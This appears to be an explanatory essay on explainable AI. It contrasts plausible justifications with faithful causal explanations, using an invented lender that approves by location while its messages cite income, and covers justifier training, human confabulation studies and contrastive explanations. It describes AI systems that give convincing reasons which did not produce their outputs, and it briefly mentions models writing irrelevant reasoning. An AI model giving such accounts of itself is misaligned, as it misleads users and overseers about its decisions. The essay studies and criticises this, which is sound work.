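# Plausible justifications and causal explanations of AI predictions

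## Justifying a prediction and explaining it

An AI system that classifies images or scores loan applications can often give a reason for its output. That reason may be a justification, which is evidence in favour of the output, or a causal explanation, which describes what made the system produce it. Often it is both, but a system can also justify a prediction with a true and sensible reason that played no part in producing it. People who work on explainable AI, the field that tries to make such systems understandable, have known about this problem since the 1980s. It matters more now that language models write fluent reasons for almost any answer.

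*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that names the species of bird in a photograph and then writes a sentence on why the name fits. It learned to write these sentences from people's descriptions of bird pictures. The paper distinguishes "introspection" systems, which explain how a model reached its output, from "justification" systems, which explain how the visible evidence fits the output. For a photograph of a western grebe, an introspection system might give the reason that filter 2, a small pattern detector inside the network, has a high activation. A justification system might give the reason that the bird has red eyes. Hendricks and colleagues chose to build a justification system.

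Each sentence had to describe the particular photograph accurately and help tell the species apart from others. "A large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" passes only the first test, because it would also fit a Laysan albatross. The red eye distinguishes the grebe. Neither test involves the classifier's computation, so a sentence could pass both even if the classifier had picked the grebe from the colour of the water.

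They preferred justification because it may be more useful to people who know little about computer vision. This seems right, since a birdwatcher can check a red eye against the photograph and use it to recognize the next grebe, but can't do anything with filter 2. A field guide helps in the same way, and readers understand that it doesn't describe how a particular observer identified a bird.

There is some evidence that justifying predictions helps people. Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, showed 33 online workers a classifier's predictions about whether share prices would rise or fall, sometimes with reasons and sometimes without. With a written justification and a chart, 84% of responses rated the information helpful, compared with 46% for the prediction alone. The workers also agreed with the classifier slightly less often (81%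 compared with 85%), as one would hope if the reasons helped them catch doubtful predictions. The accuracy of their choices rose from 24% to 32%, though both figures are below the 50% expected from random guessing. The classifier was linear, so the program could calculate each feature's effect by multiplying its weight by its value, and it used these effects to choose which reasons to mention. The result therefore supports describing the factors a model used in simple language, but it is only weak support for giving reasons that have no such link to the model.

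In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) describe a program that narrates the moves of an agent playing the arcade game Frogger, in the manner of human players thinking aloud. They deliberately do not require the narration to reflect the agent's true decision process. People found the narrating agent more satisfying than one that announced each move or one that printed numbers. Since all three agents made identical moves, those ratings can only reflect the words. Ehsan and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that people, too, may lack full access to their own reasons and make up plausible ones when pressed. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, accept the point about people but reject the conclusion. They write that justifications are good reasons for a decision, while explanations are the actual reasons, and that AI should meet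 the higher standard of explanation.

A made-up justification seems harmless when it comes from a game character, but not when someone will act on it as information about the system. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and believes that the reason reflects how the model works. In that situation, a convincing reason that doesn't reflect how the model works may be the worst outcome, worse than an obviously bad reason.

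According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field's history, Swartout's 1983 AI system XPLAIN was among the first to separate justification from explanation. The review adds that a justification can work as persuasion, as when a program supports its advice with the claim that the country's best physicians supplied the input.

Justification and explanation have proved harder to keep apart in practice than to define. *Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that answers questions about pictures, justifies its answers, and records which regions of the picture it weights most heavily at each stage. For a photograph of a skier, it gave the most weight to the skis and legs when answering, and to other parts of the scene when justifying the answer. Later work has cast doubt on whether such weights reliably show what a model uses.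 *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) explicitly aims at introspective explanations, which it defines as representing causal relationships between a system's input and its behaviour. But the improvement it reports is a closer match to human rationalizations of driving videos. This shows that the sentences resemble what people say about driving, but not that they identify what caused the car's behaviour.

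### Having a reason and acting because of it

The philosopher Donald Davidson drew the underlying distinction for human action in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001). On Davidson's account, a reason for acting consists of an attitude in favour of some kind of action and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, someone may want to lose weight and believe that exercise will do it. If this person exercises, the wish to lose weight may still have had nothing to do with it. A person can have a reason and perform the action, Davidson wrote, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". Davidson argued that the person exercised because of wanting to lose weight only if that reason caused the exercise.

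In another of Davidson's cases, a driver nearing a turn knows that drivers ought to signal, knows how to do it, and raises an arm. The driver has a reason to signal, but may have raised the arm to wave to a friend instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives a similar example, in which someone sees two reasons to vacuum early in the morning (there will be no time later, and it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour) but acts on only one of them.

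People can also be wrong about what caused their own actions. Davidson imagines poisoning a man named Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may be mistaken about which motive caused the act. So a false causal explanation isn't necessarily a lie, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

Davidson's claim that reasons are causes is still disputed. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, reports that most philosophers have accepted it since 1963, but he holds that several opponents have met Davidson's challenge, and he defends the causal view with a different argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the related idea that the reasons we act on are mental states as a minority view today. These disputes matter little for AI, because the difference between having a reason and acting on it holds whichever side is right, and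 nobody doubts that a computer program's output has causes. Davidson used "rationalization" to mean an explanation that gives the agent's real reason, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning in Ehsan and colleagues' work.

Causation alone isn't quite enough, either. Speaks (2004), in notes on *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, describes a problem that Davidson raised in a later essay. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and knows that loosening the grip would do it. The thought is so unnerving that the climber's grip loosens. The want and the belief caused the movement, but the climber never chose it. A loan model could have a similar problem if it responded to income only because a larger figure makes the application form longer. "Your income is high" would then name a real cause but give the wrong idea of how it worked. So a causal explanation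 has to identify the right factor and correctly describe how changing it would change the output.

### A lender that looks at location

An invented example makes the gap exact. Applicants for a loan have high or low income and live in the north or the south, and each of these values has probability 0.5. Income and location go together: 90% of high-income applicants live in the north, and 90% of low-income applicants live in the south. The lender's model uses location and nothing else. It approves everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south. In the past, human loan officers wrote notes on their decisions, and the notes cite income. A second part of the system has learned from those notes to write a reason for each decision. Out of 100 typical applicants, the numbers come out like this:

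| | North (approved) | South (refused) |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 45 | 5 |
| Low income | 5 | 45 |

A northern applicant receives the message "approved because your income is high". The applicant does have a high income, as do 45 of the 50 people the model approves (90%). High income is a reasonable ground for a loan, but it had no effect on this decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026), which discusses language models that account for human choices, describes this arrangement as "a successful predictor followed by a persuasive narrator".

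Some people think the applicant has no complaint. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that, if true, would make the answer make sense, and seldom want a trace of the mechanism. It also argues that a language model's reasons are correct when they are consistent with the structure of the subject. For many questions this is fair. Someone who asks why 91 is not a prime number wants to hear that it is 7 times 13, and doesn't care how the model reached the answer.

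A plausible justification fails in the lender's case. The message misleads because high income is a believable reason to approve a loan. The applicant will infer that moving south would not affect the next application, when it would lead to a rejection. An official checking whether the lender treats regions unequally would wrongly conclude that it does not. Both wanted to know about this model, but the message only gives a reason that applies to loans in general.

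### Terms

A post-hoc explanation is given after the prediction, by the same model or another one. The term refers only to timing, so it applies both to the lender's message and to the correct explanation, "approved because you live in the north". Usage varies, however. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) reserves "post-hoc rationalisation" for explanations from outside the decision process, such as those from a system with no more information than any other observer, and contrasts them with "introspective" explanations.

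A self-explanation is a language model's explanation of its own answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) points out that when a user asks for a reason afterwards, the model runs again and writes new text without looking back at the process that produced the answer. This is a good reason to be suspicious of self-explanations, but it takes experiments to find out whether they are correct.

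Chain of thought is reasoning that a language model writes out step by step before it gives its answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) counts it as a form of self-explanation and gives this example: John has five apples, he gives two away, five minus two is three, so three remain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists it separately from other free-text explanations and also places the steps before the prediction. The order matters because steps written before the answer can influence it, while a post-hoc explanation cannot. Experiments are again needed to determine whether the steps do influence it.

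Jacovi and Goldberg define the two standards people most often use to judge explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. The lender's message is highly plausible but not at all faithful. In a similar example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a text generator that learns from explanations written by people will tend to produce plausible explanations, but nothing in this setup guarantees that they are faithful.

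They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need one. A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights, because sensible-looking ones go with correct answers, but they would learn nothing about what the model used. Finally, they want faithfulness to be a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and so departs from the model on some input. That leaves open how much of an explanation has to be true (soundness) and how much it may leave out (completeness).

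An intervention can reveal the difference. It means setting one factor to a chosen value, holding everything else fixed, and seeing what changes. If the northern applicant with the high income had a low income instead, the model would still approve the loan. Changing the location to south while keeping the income high makes the model refuse. So location, not income, answers the contrastive question of why the lender approved this loan rather than refusing it. Someone who only read the lender's records could reasonably but wrongly conclude that income decides, because the lender had approved 90% of high-income applicants and 10% of low-income ones.

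## How a system learns to write reasons that fit its data

The lender's second component learned to write reasons from loan officers' notes. Real justification systems learn in much the same way. Someone collects sentences in which people describe or defend an answer, and training adjusts a text generator until it gives those sentences a high probability. The systems differ in what other input the generator receives, which affects how much it could convey about the model whose answers it justifies.

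### From bird descriptions to reasons

Hendricks and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species. People had written five sentences about each photograph, but they had not been asked to explain why the bird belonged to its species.

Training used two losses. (A loss is a measure of error that training tries to make as small as possible.) The relevance loss has the generator predict each word w of a human sentence from the words before it, the image I and the correct species C:

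L_R = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₀…wₜ, I, C)

The sums run over the N photographs in a batch and over the words of each sentence. The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which is needed because training minimises the loss. A word adds nothing to the loss if the generator gave it a probability of 1, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01.

Hendricks and colleagues give the generator the species to help it choose words. From the image alone, the generator might mistake a red eye for a red eyebrow, and adding the species makes "red eye" more likely. This probably improves the sentences, but it also means that "red eye" can come partly from what people usually write about grebes, not just from the photograph.

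The class-discriminative loss rewards sentences that identify the species. A sentence classifier first learns to predict the species from a human-written sentence alone. The generator then writes a sentence w̃ and receives the reward R(w̃) = p(C | w̃), the probability that the classifier gives to the correct species. Training minimises L_R − λE[R(w̃)], where E is the average over sentences the generator might write and λ sets the weight of the reward. In practice, training samples a sentence and makes it more likely in proportion to its reward. The classifier correctly classified only 22% of new sentences, but this was accurate enough to train the generator, and random guessing among 200 species would give 0.5%.

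The phrase "red eye" earns a high reward because it helps the sentence classifier recognize a grebe. This classifier is a different network from the one that processed the image of the bird.

### Learning from reasons people wrote

Park and colleagues collected reasons as training data because they thought descriptions were the wrong kind. Annotators saw a photograph with the correct activity and completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because..". The pointing-and-justification model predicts an answer, then writes a reason using that answer, the image and the question. On questions about pictures, judges found 33.6% of its justifications at least as good as a human one, compared with 19.2% for a captioning model that received only the image.

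The researchers worried that the generator might ignore the picture and rely on priors, meaning common patterns in the training sentences. For the picture questions, 29.70% of its justifications were exact copies of training sentences, compared with 0.66% for the activity photographs. They suspected that the training data for the picture questions had too little variety, because each question came with one human reason, while each activity photograph came with three. More varied data may well stop the copying.

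In one mistake shown in *Multimodal Explanations*, a later version of the work by Park, Hendricks and colleagues, the system mistook a photograph of someone painting the inside of a house for one of vacuuming. Its justification was that he was standing in a living room and pushing a vacuum cleaner. Such explanations helped people spot errors. Participants saw the image, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the system's answer, and guessed whether the system had been right. Explanations raised their accuracy from 57.5% to 70.0% on questions about pictures and from 51.5% to 80.5% on activities. Much of this gain could come from the text giving away the system's answer. Anyone who reads about a vacuum cleaner next to a picture of a painter can work out that the system answered "vacuuming", but still doesn't know what in the picture led to that answer. The paper acknowledges this and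 calls its model a "third-person, post-hoc rationalization type of explanation", like one person's account of what another person did.

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, did something similar for text. The task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or neither. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". Over 6,000 online workers received pairs with the correct label, highlighted the important words and wrote a reason, in this case that holding a stick means using one's hands. The network then learned both tasks from one combined loss:

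L = αL_label + (1 − α)L_explanation

The best α was 0.6. The explanation part received the correct label during training and the network's own prediction during testing. Learning to explain hardly affected accuracy (83.96%, compared with 84.01% without it). The researchers read the explanations for the first 100 test pairs and counted an explanation as correct if it was a good argument for the label. Where the predicted label was right, 34.68% of the explanations were correct.

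They also reversed the order, so that one network wrote an explanation and another predicted the label from that text alone. This raised the share of correct explanations to as much as 64.27%, with a label accuracy of 81.71%. It is an improvement because the text now influences the label, but the first network could still choose its words using a cue that it leaves out of the explanation.

### Does the answer even matter?

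In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), Rajani, McCann and colleagues trained a language model on people's reasons for the answers to multiple-choice questions. They trained this model, part of a system called CAGE, in two ways. In the version they call reasoning, it received the question and the choices, followed by "commonsense says". In the version they call rationalization, it also received the correct answer, followed by "because". A different model, BERT, chose the answers.

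The two kinds of explanation were "often identical", or differed only in word order or in which answer choice they mentioned. People who saw only an explanation, without the question, picked the model's answer 42% of the time with either kind, and picked the human answer 52% of the time with human explanations. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, point out that the CAGE explainer is connected to the model it explains only through the answer. If the explainer writes nearly the same text without the answer, even that connection is weak.

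I would not generalize too far from this—

the paper gives no count of how often the texts matched, and in other systems the answer clearly matters. Park and colleagues' comparison is one example. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, provide another, using the same human reasons as CAGE. A separate model could recover the correct answer from 62.00% of explanations when the explainer had also learned to answer the questions, and from 53.47% when it had not.

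CAGE's reasoning version also feeds its explanations to BERT, so they can affect the answer. When Rajani and colleagues rewrote 50 explanations to be misleading, accuracy on those questions fell from 60% to 30%. BERT could also get a question wrong despite a good explanation. On a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, the explanation named the correct answer, the dresser drawer, but BERT selected another option.

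### Large language models

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. People often follow an answer with "because" and a reason, so the model learns to do the same. *WT5?!* (2020) trained a language model to write a label and an explanation as one piece of text. It reports that the model's explanations often matched human ones, but warns that the model might just make up something that sounds reasonable.

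Developers then usually train the model on human preferences. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had people compare responses to the same prompt, then trained a second model to give the preferred response a higher score r. The second model's loss is −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ turns any number into a probability. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly. Raters can mark down a reason that contains a factual error or doesn't support the answer, but they can't check whether it describes the computation that produced the answer. This stage therefore mostly rewards plausibility.

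### What the training leaves out

Most of these systems share an objective. If x is the input, y the answer and e a human explanation, training adjusts the justifier to minimise

−log p(e | x, y)

on average over the human explanations. The bird system adds a reward for distinctive sentences, and language models add the preference stage. In the basic objective, the model M that needs explaining enters only through its answer, y = M(x). In e-SNLI and CAGE it doesn't enter the explanation loss even that way during training, because y is the correct answer.

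The loss is lowest when the probability the justifier gives each reason matches how often people would write it. Suppose that for high-income applicants in the north, 90% of the loan officers' notes cite income and 10% cite a steady job. A justifier that matches these proportions has an average loss of 0.33. If it instead gave half its probability to the true reason, "you live in the north", and split the rest between income and job in the same 9 to 1 ratio, its loss would be 1.02. Training would therefore push the justifier away from giving the true reason, because the officers never wrote it down.

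Neto, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish the causal relationships in the world from those a network has learned, and consider the two very likely to differ. The officers' notes are about lending in the world and contain no information about which relationships the new model learned.

### Two lenders, one reason

This leads to a short argument:

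1. Two models can agree on the data and work differently inside.
2. A justifier of this kind receives the same x and y from both.
3. It therefore gives both the same reason, which can be false of one of them.

The location-only lender needs a competitor that looks only at income. Out of the same 100 applicants, they decide as follows:

| Applicants | Number | Income-only lender | Location-only lender |
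|---|---|---|---|
| High income, north | 45 | Approves | Approves |
| High income, south | 5 | Approves | Refuses |
| Low income, north | 5 | Refuses | Approves |
| Low income, south | 45 | Refuses | Refuses |

The two lenders agree on 90 applicants. For each of these, the justifier receives the same application and decision from both lenders, so it gives every possible reason the same probability in both cases. It is equally likely to write "Approved because your income is high" for either lender, although this is true only of the first. An auditor who reads the 90 messages therefore learns nothing about which lender they came from.

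The decisions on the other ten applicants are enough to tell the lenders apart, and the reasons may even make this harder. If the old officers mentioned a guarantor whenever they approved someone on a low income, the justifier may produce a reason that mentions one when the location-only lender approves a low-income northerner.

Real networks provide good evidence for the first premise. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers on a clock face with 59 hours. Some learned to add the two angles, which is the "clock" method. Others learned the "pizza" method, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and finds which slice it falls in. Small changes to a network's design or starting weights could change which method it learned from the same data. In one network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation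 in the output scores that the researchers isolated, and the clock formula for about 75%.

Whether two networks differ also depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a way of finding a number from its remainders. An explanation at that level could be true of both networks. This reasoning doesn't apply to the lenders, because the location-only lender doesn't respond to income at any level of description.

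Larger models have the same problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reviews work on the "Rashomon set", the many models that perform about equally well on a task. It cites a 2022 finding by Brunet and colleagues that models with nearly identical accuracy can have opposite explanations, with the same feature counting for the answer in one and against it in another.

Two systems can even agree on every possible input. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares a table that stores the answer to each clock sum separately with a single rule that covers all of them. Both give the same answers with the same confidence. Changing one entry in the table can leave every other sum unchanged, while changing the rule affects many sums at once. For a clock with five hours, the table allows 100 independent changes to the predictions and the rule allows 4. Since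 no input can distinguish the two systems, telling them apart requires intervening on their internals. The difference wouldn't matter to a loan applicant, but it would to an engineer who planned to modify the system.

Some ways of testing explanations assume that the first premise is false. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature relies on what they call the Model Assumption, which they don't endorse. It holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method fails if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. On the 90 applicants, the justifier would pass this test because it gives both lenders the same reason, and a method that correctly told the lenders apart would fail.

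### When the justifier can read the model's internals

The second premise is not true of every system. The bird generator receives both the species and image features from the classifier's second-to-last layer. In e-SNLI, the label and the explanation come from the same internal summary of the two sentences. A large language model uses the same weights to produce its answer and its explanation. If h stands for these shared internals, the justifier learns p(e | x, y, h), and h could differ between two models that give the same answer.

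So the justifier may have access to the information it needs, but training does little to make it report that information. The training target is still the human sentence, which is the same whatever h contains. Even if the income-only and location-only lenders both exposed all their internals, the notes would still cite income.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether answers and explanations are linked inside T5, a language model that they trained to produce both. First they added random noise to the model's internal representation of the input words. The answers and explanations both stayed good at low noise levels and broke down at about the same higher level. For a question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model went from "have fun" and a sensible reason to "a hamburger is a hamburger". Next they identified the words that most affected the answer and hid them from the model,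 retraining it each time. This damaged the explanations more than hiding random words did. Likewise, hiding the words that most affected the explanation damaged the answers more than hiding random words did.

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these links as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, and say that a large model could learn both tasks without relying on shared information. The results seem compatible with that possibility. Noise in the input would harm two unrelated systems if both had to read it, and answering a question about hamburgers and friends requires mostly the same words as writing a sensible reason. The tests could have shown that the answer and the reason were completely unconnected, so passing them is some evidence of a connection, but it doesn't show that the stated reason produced the answer.

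Training can also lead a model to give reasons unrelated to its answers. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites several studies in which language models learned to write irrelevant reasoning and still answered accurately. Using the same weights for answers and reasons makes accurate self-explanation possible, but experiments on models' self-knowledge and activations are needed to test whether they achieve it.

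### When human reasons happen to be right

More optimistically, good models and people may use the same evidence. If income predicts repayment, an accurate lending model will probably rely on it, and the officers' reason will also be true of the model. Human reasons contain a lot of relevant evidence. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' experiments, a model that received only the human reason, without the original sentences, predicted the correct e-SNLI label 97.67% of the time.

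This makes the human reason a sensible first guess about a model. But accurate models also use shortcuts that people wouldn't mention. Camburu and colleagues describe a classifier that separated texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy, using words from the message headers such as "Posting" and "Host". In their own task, a network that reads only the second sentence gets the label right about 67% of the time, because words like "sleeping" turn up mostly in contradictions. When they trained a similar network to write explanations from the second sentence alone, only about 7 of the first 100 were correct.

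They take this as a sign that explanations are harder to fake than labels. That is encouraging for getting a system to learn the task properly, but less so if the system produces both, since the label part could respond to "sleeping" while the explanation part uses both sentences to write a good argument.

Human reasons can also be insufficient evidence for a label. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) tested whether human rationales in six datasets give a model enough information to predict the human label. It found some examples where they do not, and others where the automatic measures of fidelity were misleading.

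### Where the human reasons come from

The workers who wrote the reasons for e-SNLI and CAGE were given the correct answer first. CAGE's workers had to say why it was the most appropriate choice, and when that was difficult they sometimes just ruled out the others. The reasons in both datasets therefore justify a given answer rather than report how the workers reached a decision.

Even sincere explanations of one's own decisions can be wrong. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with general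 theories about what would plausibly cause it.

In 2005 Johansson, Hall and colleagues published the first choice-blindness experiment. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials, or no more than 26% if we include people who later said they had suspected something. Many gave reasons that fitted only the rejected face, such as liking earrings that the woman they had actually chosen wasn't wearing. In a similar test the group later ran with jam and tea in a supermarket, shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

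Critics have questioned how much follows from these studies. Newell and Shanks (2014) argue that the stocking shoppers may have inspected the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one if it seemed at least as good. Position would then have affected the choice only by setting the order of comparison, and "it seemed better made" could be an honest report of the immediate cause. Choice blindness shows that people will defend a choice they didn't make, but this doesn't necessarily mean they are wrong about why they made their real choices. In 2013 Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment but had an interviewer help some participants recall how they had chosen. Those participants detected 80% of the swaps. Wang holds that verbal reports can be useful data under assumptions about how people produced them.

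For the lender, even occasional mistakes of this kind could matter. Suppose the old officers favoured northern applicants without realizing it and sincerely wrote "high income" in their notes. A model trained on their decisions could learn to favour northern applicants, while a justifier trained on their notes would learn to cite high income. The justifier would then give false reasons for the model's decisions, even though both had copied the officers accurately.

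## Contrastive questions: why this output rather than that one

Someone who asks why a lender approved a loan often wants to know why it didn't refuse. In the question "why P rather than Q?", P is the fact (what happened) and Q is the foil (the alternative the questioner has in mind). Changing the foil can change the right answer, even when the fact stays the same.

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, illustrates this with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a journalist asked him why he robbed banks, Sutton supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing at all.

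### The Difference Condition

Miller builds on the Difference Condition, which the philosopher Peter Lipton proposed in 1990. To explain why P rather than Q, Lipton wrote, "we must cite a causal difference between P and not-Q". That means citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. In an example from Hesslow that Miller cites, a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. Oxygen was also a cause, but barns that don't burn contain oxygen too, so it is the cigarette that explains why this barn burned when others didn't.

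So a reason can fail because it isn't a cause of the fact, or because it is a cause that the foil shares. "Your income is high" fails in the first way, since the location-only lender's decision depends on location, not income. "You completed the form" fails in the second way. If the lender rejects incomplete forms, completing the form may be a cause of the approval, but the applicants it refused in the south completed the form too.

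The philosopher Temple objected that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?", so contrastive questions are not a distinct kind of question. Lipton replied that answering Temple's version would take a full explanation of P and another of not-Q, whereas people can answer the contrastive question with much less. Miller illustrates this with a toy program that identifies insects and spiders from a table of features. Someone who knows only that the insect in a picture has four wings can correctly explain why the program called it a bee rather than a fly, since a fly has two. Citing its six legs would not answer the question, because flies also have six.

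Lipton's reply seems right, although the answer about wings is incomplete. In Miller's table, bees also have a stinger and flies don't, and the program outputs "unknown" for any combination not in the table. It would therefore output "unknown" for an insect with two wings and a stinger, and its answer would change from "bee" to "fly" only if both features changed.

### "Rather than" and "but"

Miller distinguishes two kinds of contrastive question. A "rather than" question compares what happened with something that could have happened in the same situation but didn't. A "but" question compares two things that both happened, such as the lender approving one applicant but refusing another. It can also compare two versions of a model, such as why last year's model approved an application but the updated one refuses it.

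According to Miller, answering a contrastive question with two complete explanations makes the answer longer and less relevant, because the person still has to find the difference between them. The problem is worse with justifications, which can suggest the wrong difference. Suppose the location-only lender approves a high earner in the north and refuses one in the south. The justifier writes "high income" for the first. For the second, it writes whatever the old officers usually wrote when they refused a high earner, perhaps "large existing debts". Both statements may be true, and each is a sensible reason for its decision, but together they suggest that the applicants' debts led to the different outcomes, when the lender used only their location.

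### Contrasts that come from the data

The bird system of Hendricks and colleagues was rewarded in training for sentences that identify the species. The reward measured which phrases separate the species in people's descriptions, so the system can seem to answer contrastive questions about the image classifier when it doesn't. For example, "It has a red eye" correctly says how a western grebe differs from a Laysan albatross, but it doesn't explain why the classifier chose one over the other if the classifier went by the colour of the water.

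Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, propose a measure that shows the gap in numbers. The weight of evidence that a feature e gives for one class h over another class h′ is

log [P(e | h) / P(e | h′)]

If a fever is twice as likely in people with flu as in people without it, it has a weight of log 2 in favour of flu. Among applicants the location-only lender approves, 90% have a high income, compared with 10% of those it refuses. High income therefore has a weight of log 9, or about 2.2, in favour of approval, even though the model ignores it. Living in the north has infinite weight, because the lender refuses nobody there, so a ranking by weight would put the true cause first. But if the explanation covered only the features loan officers normally discuss, and location wasn't one of them, income could easily rank first.

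Language models can also write contrasts about the world. In Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021), *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, a model fills in templates such as "P are … while Q are …". For example, if the question is whether someone who wanted a sweeter snack ate the peanuts or the raisins, a suitable contrast is that peanuts are salty while raisins tend to be sweet. This is a good reason to answer "raisins", but it describes the snacks rather than the model, which writes it without being told the correct answer. A second model reads the contrast before choosing an answer, so the contrast can influence the choice, but whether it does would have to be tested.

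### Which features guarantee an output, and which can change it

Researchers can define these explanations exactly for models that they can write as logical rules. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds. Let x be an input and M(x) the model's output.

An abductive explanation answers "why this output?". It is a set S of features whose values guarantee the output whatever values the other features take:

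M(x′) = M(x) for every input x′ that matches x on S

A contrastive explanation answers "why not something else?". It is a set C of features such that changing only those features can change the output:

M(x′) ≠ M(x) for at least one input x′ that matches x on everything outside C

Both sets must be minimal, which means that the condition fails if we take any feature out.

Suppose the lender now uses a new rule with three features. It approves people who live in the north and have either a high income or a guarantor. One applicant lives in the north and has both. The explanations for this approval are:

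| Abductive (guarantees approval) | Contrastive (changing it can lead to refusal) |
|---|---|
| Location and income | Location |
| Location and guarantor | Income and guarantor |

Under this rule, "your income is high" is partly right, because income and location together guarantee approval. But this applicant also has a guarantor, so losing the high income alone would not lead to a refusal. The applicant would have to lose both the high income and the guarantor.

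Ignatiev and colleagues prove that each column determines the other. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a list. The abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. In the example, hitting both {location} and {income, guarantor} requires location plus either income or guarantor, which gives the left column. Hitting both sets in the left column requires either location alone or income and guarantor together, which gives the right column.

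A set of features that guarantees the output must overlap with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, we could change the output without changing any feature in the set. Conversely, a set that overlaps with every contrastive explanation must guarantee the output. If it didn't, we could change the output by changing only features outside the set, and those features would contain a contrastive explanation that doesn't overlap with the set.

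The duality also helps check explanations that people find by hand. Ignatiev and colleagues give an example in which a program predicts that someone will read an article because it is short and starts a new thread. They state that this is the only abductive explanation. But by their own rules, the program also predicts "reads" for any short article by a known author, whether or not the thread is new, so those two features are also enough for the prediction.

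The duality doesn't hold for every contrastive question. Suppose the lender changes its rule again, so that northern applicants with neither a high income nor a guarantor are referred to a manager instead of being approved. Our applicant was approved rather than refused because of location, but approved rather than referred because of the income and the guarantor. If refusal is the foil, location is the only contrastive explanation and therefore the only minimal hitting set. But living in the north doesn't guarantee approval, since the applicant could still be referred. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore limit their result to the question "why not anything else?".

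They computed all the explanations of both kinds for models made of many decision trees, on six datasets. The average time per case ranged from about 0.1 to 17 seconds, depending on the dataset. The contrastive explanations tended to be smaller, and many contained only one feature.

In another experiment, a model of the same type learned to distinguish real handwritten digits from fakes made by a neural network. For a real image of a 6, the researchers found many single pixels that could each change the verdict, including some at the edge. Some fakes had grey pixels at the edges, which real images seldom have, and the model had learned to rely on them. A person defending the same verdict would probably have talked about the shape of the 6.

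### Supplying the missing fact

Searching for the smallest change is much harder in ordinary text, which has no short list of features to try. Instead, researchers can ask a language model what made the difference and then change that. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026), six fairly small language models answered questions by choosing among several candidates, each with a short profile. The models then named a candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked.

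One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, and its stated reason was that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to the profile saying that the director had died in 2010 and asked again. This time the model chose *The Hole in the Wall* and gave the new sentence as its reason. The sentence was false, but that doesn't matter for the test, since the model had ruled out the film only for missing information.

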